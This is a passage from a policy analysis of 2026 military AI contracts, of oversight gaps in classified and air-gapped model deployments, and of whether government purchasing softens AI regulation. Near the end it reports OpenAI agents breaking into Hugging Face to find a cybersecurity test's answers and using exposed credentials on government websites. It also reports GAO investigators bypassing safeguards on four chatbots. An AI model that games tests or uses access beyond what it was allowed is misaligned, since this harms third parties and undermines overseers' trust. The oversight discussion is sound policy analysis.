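OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The two sentences OpenAI quoted do not include this assurance. The Intercept (2026) observed that OpenAI was defending the deal through executives' posts on X, which are much harder to enforce than a contract.

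### What happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful request

Suppose Pentagon lawyers approve a plan to use OpenAI's model to rank people in a foreign city as possible targets, but one of OpenAI's classifiers blocks an analyst's request. The block takes effect immediately because OpenAI runs the safety stack. The analyst can complain to the company's security-cleared engineers, who can adjust the classifier or leave it unchanged.

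If OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use and the company doesn't change it, the Pentagon can argue that OpenAI has broken its promise to allow all lawful purposes. OpenAI can reply that it kept "full discretion" over the safety stack. However, that phrase comes from the company's description of the deal, not from the contract clauses it published, so outsiders can't tell which side would win.

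Tillipman infers the Pentagon's likely answer from Hegseth's January memo, which told officials to use models without policy limits on lawful military work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to expect some friction. Tillipman quotes him telling staff that they don't get to make operational decisions, and that he hoped good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". If he is right, OpenAI's control depends partly on having better models than a competitor that refuses less.

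OpenAI's position became weaker in June, when Trump told agencies not to let vendors block AI systems that their missions depend on.

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon violated it, but that might be difficult in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

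In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman argued that OpenAI's day-to-day control over the cloud and the safety stack could nevertheless restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's proposed contract limits would have.

The Pentagon tried to reduce refusals. OpenAI told The Intercept that the clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" came from an earlier Pentagon draft, and that officials removed it when the company objected. If that is accurate, the Pentagon gave way on this point before it cut off Anthropic. It may be less willing to do so now that it has several suppliers.

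### How Google's terms compare

Google signed its classified agreement on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract to give the Pentagon access to Google's models. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the parts of the wording that The Information obtained.

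| | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, April |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Domestic surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" for it | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | "Should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight |
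| Safety settings | OpenAI says it has full discretion | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Google's weapons term covers more activities than OpenAI's because it mentions target selection. But it uses the weaker "should not" rather than "shall not", and experts told Nolan that the wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

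Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract would require it to remove a technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. OpenAI's published terms leave open whether it would have to do the same. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its agreement and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

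Woo reported in The Information that Google proposed extra language during the talks to limit how the Pentagon could use its models. The company still says AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

The Pentagon may have had more bargaining power by April. When OpenAI negotiated, officials were about to lose their only frontier model on classified networks, and by the time Google negotiated, OpenAI and xAI had signed. But Google may also have cared less about the wording or worried less about a public reaction.

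Nolan reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to terms similar to Google's and OpenAI's. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* also describes the language as similar across the deals. The terms may still differ in important ways, as OpenAI's and Google's safety terms do.

### What employees and users changed

OpenAI's agreement provoked an immediate backlash. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a boycott of ChatGPT helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

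OpenAI announced its amendment three days after reaching the original agreement. Tillipman attributes the change to the backlash, not to any formal legal review, and the timing supports her view. The announced amendment strengthened the surveillance terms but left "all lawful purposes" and the weapons clause unchanged.

Employee protest at Google had less effect than it did in 2018, when a petition with thousands of signatures helped persuade the company not to renew its Maven contract. The Next Web reported that Google confirmed its military deal one day after more than 580 employees had urged its chief executive to refuse it. By early May about 1,000 had signed the appeal, but the company told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

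A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She also thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the deal. Pressure from users may have mattered more, because OpenAI faced a boycott while Google's agreement attracted much less public attention.

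Google has still turned down some military work. In February it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. The Next Web suggests that Google distinguishes between selling general access to its models and building a particular weapon. That distinction may have little practical effect on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use a general model for weapons work.

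### Contracts, competition or changed beliefs?

Contract pressure best explains the 2026 changes. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms in January, and by the end of April OpenAI, xAI and Google had all accepted them in nearly those words. A new belief in the importance of national defence could explain why a company wanted to work with the military, but not why three companies adopted the same standard within about two months. Even Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks, but it kept the two that mattered most to it.

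The threat of exclusion probably mattered more than the money, since the Pentagon's publicly recorded payments were tiny compared with these companies' revenue. Nolan notes that Google could argue that refusing the terms would bring serious legal and business risks. Each developer also had reason to think a competitor would accept whatever it refused. Altman told staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

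The contracts therefore put pressure on developers partly through competition. Even a buyer that spends little can change policies across the industry if every company fears being the only one to refuse.

OpenAI says it had other motives, including calming the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers. It asked officials to offer all developers the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. These motives may be sincere, but they better explain why OpenAI wanted a deal than why it accepted this particular standard.

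The earlier changes have more than one plausible cause. OpenAI cited its work with DARPA on cybersecurity tools when it explained its 2024 rewrite, so the prospect of government work clearly played a part, but that project was very different from supplying a model for "all lawful purposes". Google might have removed its pledge to bid for the contract it won five months later, or because its leaders had changed their minds about military AI, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

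Meta offers the weakest evidence that contracts led developers to loosen their policies, because it gives Llama away. Clegg's argument about competition with China is at least consistent with a motive other than winning contracts. But Meta did have a commercial interest in good relations with the military. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) describes its partnership with the defence company Anduril to develop wearable devices for American soldiers.

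Meta extended Llama to American allies in 2025, and OpenAI anticipates in its principles national security work with allied democracies. This weakens the case that Pentagon pressure alone led them to loosen their policies, because a developer trying only to satisfy the Pentagon would have no reason to relax its rules for other governments. It doesn't prove that the companies' beliefs changed. Both present this work as a way to help democracies compete with authoritarian states, but it also lets them reach more customers.

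Hiring former defence officials makes it harder to tell whether a developer loosened its policy to win contracts or because its staff came to believe in the work. Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives on national security at OpenAI, was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary. People with her experience can help a company win contracts and can also persuade colleagues that the work is worth doing.

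### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic loosened a different policy in the week of its exclusion. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

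Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum the same day, but there is no good public evidence that either event caused the other. Semafor reported that Anthropic had made the change to avoid slowing its development. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude and had not asked Anthropic to train models faster, so the change would have been an odd concession to it.

The policy was a comprehensive rewrite, so Anthropic is unlikely to have drafted it in response to that day's meeting. But the dispute had been building since the autumn, so it may still have had some influence. Competition with other developers is a simpler explanation, and would have given Anthropic a reason to drop the pledge even if it had never sold anything to the Pentagon.

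## What can overseers not see in classified and air-gapped deployments?

A usage policy works only if someone can tell when a user has broken it. On a classified network, the developer often can't tell, and Congress, auditors and courts may not even know that anyone used a model. Where the model runs and who keeps the records largely determine what each of them can find out.

### One request on three systems

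Suppose a military analyst gives a model 400 surveillance reports and asks which buildings are most likely to hold missiles. The model lists 12, and one is a clinic. Such reports would normally be classified, but assume for comparison that she could send them to any of three systems.

The developer can see the most when the vendor runs the government cloud. Requests go to servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, where classifiers can screen them before the model answers. The vendor knows which version of the model replied, can count refusals and can investigate alerts. Whether its staff may read the requests depends on the contract. Microsoft lets some customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure with highly sensitive data apply to opt out of prompt storage and human review. It warns that without human review, its abuse detection "may be less accurate". GSA's draft clause for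 civilian agencies contained an "eyes off" rule with a similar effect, so a vendor may see little even when it is connected to the system.

OpenAI's February agreement with the Pentagon is the best-documented example of a classified cloud deployment with cleared vendor staff. OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers there and has cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop", which could mean anything from reading a sample of requests to being on call.

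OpenAI says this arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It could probably catch an analyst asking for something its classifiers recognise as forbidden. The mistake about the clinic is much harder to catch, because the request was legitimate and the answer looks like any other, so a classifier would have to know what stood on that site. An OpenAI employee who did spot the mistake couldn't simply describe it to uncleared colleagues who train the next model. Someone would first have to remove the classified details, which might be what explained the error.

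In an air-gapped deployment, the developer hands over a finished model, and the government or a contractor runs it on a network with no connection to the internet or the developer. An analyst using the model can see whether it refuses or complies with a request, but the developer finds out only if someone tells it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its position this way to a federal appeals court in April. Anthropic also can't see the risk scores that Claude Gov records, and it is unclear who reads them.

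The entries for the classified cloud below rely on OpenAI's account of its own deployment. Other companies' arrangements may give their staff less access.

| | Vendor-run government cloud | Classified cloud with cleared vendor staff | Air-gapped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Agency; vendor's systems; vendor's reviewers if the contract allows | Agency; vendor's classifiers; probably some cleared vendor staff | Agency and any contractor running the system |
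| Refusals | User; vendor | User; probably cleared vendor staff | User; agency if it keeps a log |
| Misuse alerts | Vendor, which can notify the agency | Vendor's cleared staff; agency if they pass alerts on | Agency, if it has a monitoring tool and someone reads the results |
| Model version | Vendor; agency if told | Vendor, cloud provider and agency | Agency; vendor knows what it delivered, but perhaps not what is still running |
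| Incidents | Vendor and agency, each knowing what it has noticed | Agency and cleared vendor staff | Agency; vendor only if told |

Congress, inspectors general and courts don't appear in the table because they don't normally watch these systems directly. They have to ask for records, which exist only if the agency or vendor kept them.

An integrator makes the records harder to interpret. In a system such as Palantir's Maven, an analyst may press a button, and the software may build the prompt from maps, reports and its own instructions. If the clinic then appears on a target list, the cause could be an old map, a badly worded instruction or the model itself. An investigator would need records from both the integrator's software and the model to find out which.

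### What a developer loses with the connection

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. One question about where a person lives may be harmless, but 5,000 such questions from one account look like surveillance. A developer with no connection to the deployed model can't see any of these requests. Tillipman argues that enforcement of military AI agreements depends on the technical controls a vendor can keep once its model is inside a government system or another company's platform. In Claude's case, those controls were mostly what Anthropic had trained into the model beforehand.

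Before Google signed its classified agreement, employees wrote a letter, reported by Space War, calling the company's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons technically unenforceable, because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. A second letter urged Google to refuse classified work for the time being. Google could still have trained refusals into the model before delivery, but the agreement lets the government ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings.

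Fixes also take longer to arrive. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain phrase makes a model ignore its safety training. The developer can update the classifiers on a connected system the same day, but on an air-gapped network someone has to bring the update in, test it and install it. If the weakness is in the model itself, the fix has to wait for a new model.

Isolated sites can fall behind in ordinary use too. On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer it shares with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories on a classified network. OpenAI had released o3's successor, GPT-5, three weeks earlier. The laboratories planned to use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. A short delay does little harm to this research, but if OpenAI found a serious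 flaw in o3, Los Alamos would be exposed to that flaw until the laboratory installed a replacement.

A developer also learns less about rare failures. Suppose a flaw affects one request in 100,000. A commercial service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 examples a day, enough for engineers to look for a pattern. A classified network where 10,000 people each send ten requests a day would produce about one a day. The users might not recognise it as a fault, and the developer would never see it.

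A developer that can't see how its model performs can still ask, but Anthropic's experience suggests that asking is risky. The Pentagon had complained that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Parloff (2026) reports that James Harlow, the government's lawyer in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, told Judge Rita Lin in July that no company executive should be questioning how and why the military used its technology. Harlow said the contractor had been concerned "by the mere asking".

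Lin wondered whether the executive was only asking if Claude was suited to the task. Harlow said the record ruled that out and that the executive was asking whether the use was proper. Even if Harlow was right about this executive, other developers may decide it is safer to ask nothing, not even whether the model is working.

### Why governments isolate models

The most obvious reason to isolate a model is secrecy. An analyst's questions can be as sensitive as the answers, since an adversary who saw a sudden run of requests about one port would learn where the military was looking. When Microsoft put GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024, company executive William Chappell said the government didn't want a model to learn from users' questions and later reveal them. Fortune (2024) reported that the model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them,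 and that about 10,000 people could in theory use it.

With an air gap, the government doesn't have to trust that a vendor will never train on stored prompts or lose them to hackers. The air gap isn't needed to keep the model static, because a model's weights change only when someone retrains it.

An isolated copy should also keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, suffers a cyberattack or falls out with the president. NSPM-11, the White House's June directive, calls for an AI supply chain "that cannot be severed in times of conflict". A unit that relies on a distant cloud could lose its model if an enemy jams the link. A local copy avoids that if the unit has the computing power to run it.

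The Pentagon also wants to stop vendors from interfering, and an air gap does this well once a model is installed. But it doesn't protect against limits the vendor trains into the next version, which was the Pentagon's remaining worry about Claude. Harlow told Lin that officials could take apart a rifle to check it but could not inspect a frontier model that way. This is a good reason to test every update, whichever vendor supplies it.

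These are strong reasons to keep a developer's staff from seeing an agency's prompts, but much weaker reasons to withhold records from overseers who work for the government and hold the necessary clearances.

### What each overseer can reach

Congress has the strongest legal claim to information. The National Security Act requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and the armed services committees can demand briefings on military programmes. But the president can limit early notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and the Pentagon can restrict reports on some of its most secret programmes to the senior members of a few committees. Those members may not have help from the staff who understand AI, so they might not know to ask which model an agency used or whether it kept a log.

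The notices Congress does receive may omit the information it most needs. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, he had to explain his reasons to congressional committees. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he had not identified in his letters which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Congress could require fuller reports by law, but in April Axios described it as far from passing limits on military AI.

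GAO, Congress's auditor, has a legal right to agency records. It employs auditors with security clearances and has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. It can sue an agency that withholds records, unless they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It may therefore have a much poorer view of how an intelligence agency uses a model than of how the Pentagon buys one. GAO has also found weaknesses in the Pentagon's data on Other Transaction agreements, which might make it hard to compile a full list of AI deals.

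Inspectors general are better placed to read the logs, because they work inside the agencies and have broad access to records. However, the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an audit or investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, if he considers this necessary for national security. He must then explain the decision to Congress. The office's independence also suffered in January 2025, when Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them.

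The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The director has a legal right to all the Pentagon records the job requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46, arguing that much of its work was redundant and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

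Other Pentagon staff still test frontier models. According to Lin's order, evaluators give Claude prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. But an official who wants to deploy a model quickly has a reason to accept a weak test, and the operational test office exists partly to catch that. The cuts to that office are hard to reconcile with Harlow's argument that frontier models are unusually difficult to inspect. Even at full strength, the office could test a model before deployment but might not see what a command does with it six months later.

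NSPM-11 set an early October deadline for standard testing methods, but officials have to publish them only "where appropriate". Such tests, including a classified benchmark for frontier models, can show what a model is capable of but not what people have asked it to do.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can obtain classified records and has published detailed reports on surveillance. Its legal remit is counterterrorism, so it might have no authority over a model that selects targets in a war with another state. It also lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members. Agencies have their own privacy officers, but those officers report to the leaders whose programmes they review.

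Courts can order the government to produce evidence, and judges can examine secrets in private, but only after someone brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI model would face the same difficulty. Even if they had proof, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of the case.

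The Anthropic lawsuit shows how little a judge may learn even when the plaintiff is a large company with good lawyers. Parloff reports that Lin asked whether any agency had expanded its use of Claude since the designation. Harlow objected that the question called for confidential information about national security tools, but suggested that the government might be able to submit something later. He also said that the executive's exact question about the military operation was unsuitable for the public record. Lin could rule on the designation without these details, but a court deciding whether a particular use of Claude was lawful would need them.

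Journalists have no right to classified records, which the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure, but they have revealed more to the public than most official overseers. The Washington Post reported that Claude was generating proposed targets in Maven, and The Information obtained the wording of Google's classified agreement. Anthropic has listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude, but the list doesn't show how often the model was wrong. A reporter with a good source may learn of one bad answer but have no way to check whether it was typical.

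### Uses missing from the public inventories

Most US civilian agencies have to publish an annual list of how they use AI. The rules exempt national security systems, and they don't require the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies to list individual uses. The Energy Department publishes a list, but it would not have to include the classified use of o3 on Venado, even though Los Alamos announced the deployment in a press release. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security.

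The Biden administration had tried to fill this gap inside government. According to EPIC, the administration's framework for national security AI banned certain uses, set minimum risk-management practices, and identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, which agencies were required to inventory. The inventories would have shown overseers with clearances, though not the public, where to start looking.

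NSPM-11 cancelled that framework. The governance policy due in September was meant to include reporting requirements and to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules exempt the Pentagon from listing individual uses, so consistency with them would not by itself restore the inventory. The published sections of NSPM-11 define "AI incident response" but don't require anyone to report an incident. The new policy or NSPM-11's classified annex could add that requirement.

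### How to make classified use visible

Secure logs would help every overseer with legal access. A useful log would record the request, the answer, any refusal, the model version and what the user did next. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that if anyone deleted or altered an entry, the fingerprints would no longer match. The inspector general could hold a second copy. NSPM-11 already says AI systems should be controllable, a term it defines to include the ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system", and an agency would probably need records to do that.

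Text costs little to store, but reviewing it takes a lot of staff time. In the example of 10,000 users and 100,000 requests a day, reviewing 1% would mean reading 1,000 requests daily. If a cleared reviewer can assess 200 a day, a single network would need five full-time reviewers. They would be good at spotting common problems. If 2% of requests concerned Americans, for example, each day's sample would include about 20 of them. But a failure that happened once a day would appear in the sample only about once every 100 days, so reviewers would also need automatic alerts and reports from users.

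A central log also creates a security risk. It would gather in one place the questions that an agency had kept in separate compartments, so a spy who stole it would learn a great deal. Agencies could instead keep each log in the same compartment as the work and give an inspector access to one compartment at a time. This would be safer but would make patterns across programmes harder to find.

Classified incident reports would cover rare but serious cases. An agency could be required to tell its inspector general and the relevant committees within a few days if a model contributed to an unlawful search, a mistaken strike or a leak of secrets. It could then send the developer a version without the operational details, such as "the model misidentified a medical building because it relied on an old label". The developer could then work on the fault without learning where the building was.

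The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an incident. If every wrong answer counts, there will be too many reports to read. If only confirmed deaths or legal violations count, overseers won't learn of near misses that might have helped them prevent those harms. Units also have a reason not to report their own mistakes, and a commander may sincerely blame the analyst rather than the model. A log would let an inspector check some of these judgements afterwards.

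Evaluators with clearances, from a government testing office or an outside institute, could use realistic data to test the exact model version an agency is running and compare their results with the logs. Some of the facilities for this may soon exist. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it, and allows joint exercises in which agencies and willing companies try to make models fail.

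Building such a team would take time. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, long enough for a developer to replace its leading model more than once. Few people have both the technical skill and a clearance, and many of them work for the developers or the agencies they would be evaluating. Evaluators who depend on the Pentagon for access may also hesitate to criticise it. Congress could make this less likely by funding them separately and requiring them to send their findings to its committees as well as to the Pentagon. The committees would then have to hire cleared staff who could understand the findings.

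## Does being a customer make the US government a softer regulator?

An overseer who can see what a model has done still has to decide whether to act. The softer-regulation hypothesis is that the more a government depends on a developer, the less it will regulate that developer, provided other factors are equal, such as the danger, the regulator's legal powers and the politics of the people in charge.

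The government's dependence on a model should make a regulator more reluctant to suspend it than to fine its developer. Suppose suspending a flawed model for a month would prevent $50 million of harm to the public but cost federal agencies $80 million in lost work. The regulator would suspend the model if it considered only the public harm, but not if it also counted the agencies' losses. A fine wouldn't interrupt the agencies' work. The best tests of the hypothesis are therefore decisions that would cut off the government's own supply.

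### How dependence could soften a regulator

Officials may fear losing a supplier they can't replace. This fear is probably weaker for AI than for rockets, but the Pentagon has more to lose from a failure of ChatGPT or Grok now that its Maven users have moved to them.

A regulator may also need the company's help to understand an incident. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the State Department learned from Anthropic itself that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. An official who relies on such disclosures might avoid antagonising the company that makes them. This would be true even if the government bought nothing, so it is only partly an effect of procurement.

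Staff move in both directions between the government and AI companies. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as part-time officers, and OpenAI has hired a former senior Pentagon official. An official who hopes to work for a developer might regulate it less strictly, although a reputation for strictness can also attract employers.

Finally, officials have their own stake in adoption. GSA presents the savings from its AI deals as an achievement, so suspending one of those products would embarrass the agency. Buyers and overseers also overlap at the White House level. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy and recommend how to oversee the technology.

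### What would count as capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of why regulators favour the companies they regulate. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule and each voter loses too little to organise against it. He tested this on American truck weight limits in the 1930s and found that states tended to set stricter limits where trucks competed more directly with railways.

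In Stigler's theory, companies may prefer demanding rules to weak ones if the demanding rules keep out competitors. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials at the White House in August to discuss the regulation of frontier models. Smaller developers were unhappy that the government kept the resulting rules private. They may be right to worry, but nobody can tell whether the rules favour large companies without reading them.

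Daniel Carpenter and David Moss thought scholars diagnosed regulatory capture too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), they set three conditions for diagnosing it. A researcher should say what policy would serve the public interest, show that actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

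By this standard, a government that protects an important supplier is not necessarily captured. The supplier may have done nothing to win that protection, and lost work at federal agencies does harm the public. FedRAMP's approval of Microsoft's cloud suite comes closer to capture, because reviewers said the company never gave them the detail they needed, but it is hard to show that Microsoft delayed on purpose.

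### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four safeguards that companies should put in place:

- internal controls on what models can do, including controls to stop them hacking other systems unintentionally
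- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord has no legal force. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former staff member of CFIUS, the federal committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the accord's wording. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the safeguards, but they say they "will" only meet regularly to establish standards. By contrast, the law requires CFIUS's own agreements with companies to be verifiable and enforceable.

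The companies also choose their own auditors, since the accord doesn't appoint one. Nor does it set a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In December the companies accepted some deadlines, so the public will at least be able to see whether they miss them. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, they promised to have the internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and the oversight committee should meet by 31 January 2027.

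This is soft regulation, but little suggests that procurement caused it. Anthropic signed the same terms as OpenAI even though the Pentagon bars its products. The heads of Microsoft and Palantir, both important suppliers, attended the meeting without signing. Two administrations with very different views on AI have also used this same weak instrument. President Biden obtained more detailed voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, two years before the large Pentagon awards, when the government was not yet much of a customer.

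### Overriding state laws

Federal attempts to block state AI laws benefit developers more directly. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 to 1. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The department has since folded that work into a broader Super Intelligence Task Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors should notify it, if it asks, before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. This is a reasonable way to keep two offices from pursuing the same case, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to protect a supplier.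 The department announced the task force only on 5 November, and there is no public evidence that it has stopped a case.

Procurement probably didn't start this campaign, given the timing. In January 2025, Trump ordered officials to end Biden's AI rules (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*), and the House voted the month before OpenAI received the first of the four $200 million Pentagon agreements. Officials might have been thinking about contracts they expected to sign, but the more obvious reason is that they opposed AI regulation.

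There is better evidence of industry influence. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI rules in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, which meets part of Carpenter and Moss's third condition. But Anthropic, another supplier, publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so selling to the government did not lead every developer to seek the same protection.

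### The federal probes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, as Axios first reported. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the wider investigation of the two companies began in the summer. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

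The FTC did not pursue Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded, while leaving OpenAI alone. A government that protected its suppliers might have done so. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Ferguson co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force with Michael, so he works closely with the government's buyers.

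This is good evidence that government purchases haven't given AI developers general immunity. It is weaker evidence about agencies that rely on AI for their main work, because the FTC, unlike a military using AI in a campaign, doesn't depend on ChatGPT, and a subpoena doesn't interrupt anyone's access to AI. An investigation can also end without a penalty.

Congress has looked into the companies too. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in September. In November GAO released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In less than 12 hours of testing on each platform, its investigators bypassed the safeguards on all four and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack (MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*). GAO did not say which platform had which failures, and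 it had run too few trials to compare them fairly. Both examples show that Congress can still scrutinise government suppliers, but legislators are little affected if an agency loses access to a model.

The White House has also become tougher. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must report such incidents immediately and repair any harm, which it called "not optional". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

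The Force named no penalty, however. Eight days later its head, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The Force has until early February 2027 to send Trump its recommendations. Until a statute or regulation requires reports, a company that stays silent risks officials' anger more than a legal sanction.

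### How OpenAI's customers reacted to its incidents

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets (Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). The federal government was increasing its purchases from OpenAI at the time.

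| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 4 August | Nextgov reports that government users can get GPT-5.6 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on the attack |
| 31 August | The Pentagon adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil |
| 10 September | GSA announces a 27-month deal with OpenAI |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses incidents on US government websites |
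| 1 October | The new GSA deal takes effect |
| 14 October | The FTC sends its subpoenas |

*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) points out that one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in the attack only weeks before the August release. When GSA announced the September deal, it did not mention the attack, but it said the agreement included GSA's AI terms for safeguarding government data.

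The incidents OpenAI disclosed on 25 September were less serious. One agent found login details exposed online and used them to reach Census Bureau data that was already public. Other agents copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI found no sign that they had entered SEC accounts or seen private data, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

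Transluce, an AI security firm, also said that an OpenAI agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's civil rights website. OpenAI was still investigating that claim. Transluce found suspicious activity on sites linked to the Navy, the Justice Department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but couldn't show that OpenAI's agents were responsible (Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*).

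The agencies' public responses were mild. The SEC said it was in contact with OpenAI and knew of no access to private information. The Commerce Department, which runs the Census Bureau, stressed that the data was public. The Education Department reviewed its systems and found no damage. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* mentions no agency that suspended ChatGPT or added conditions to its use, though an agency could have done either without announcing it.

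GSA may not have known about the government websites when it made the deal. When OpenAI disclosed the incidents, it said it had told the agencies "in recent weeks", which could mean before or after 10 September. GSA did know about Hugging Face, because OpenAI had published its report two weeks earlier.

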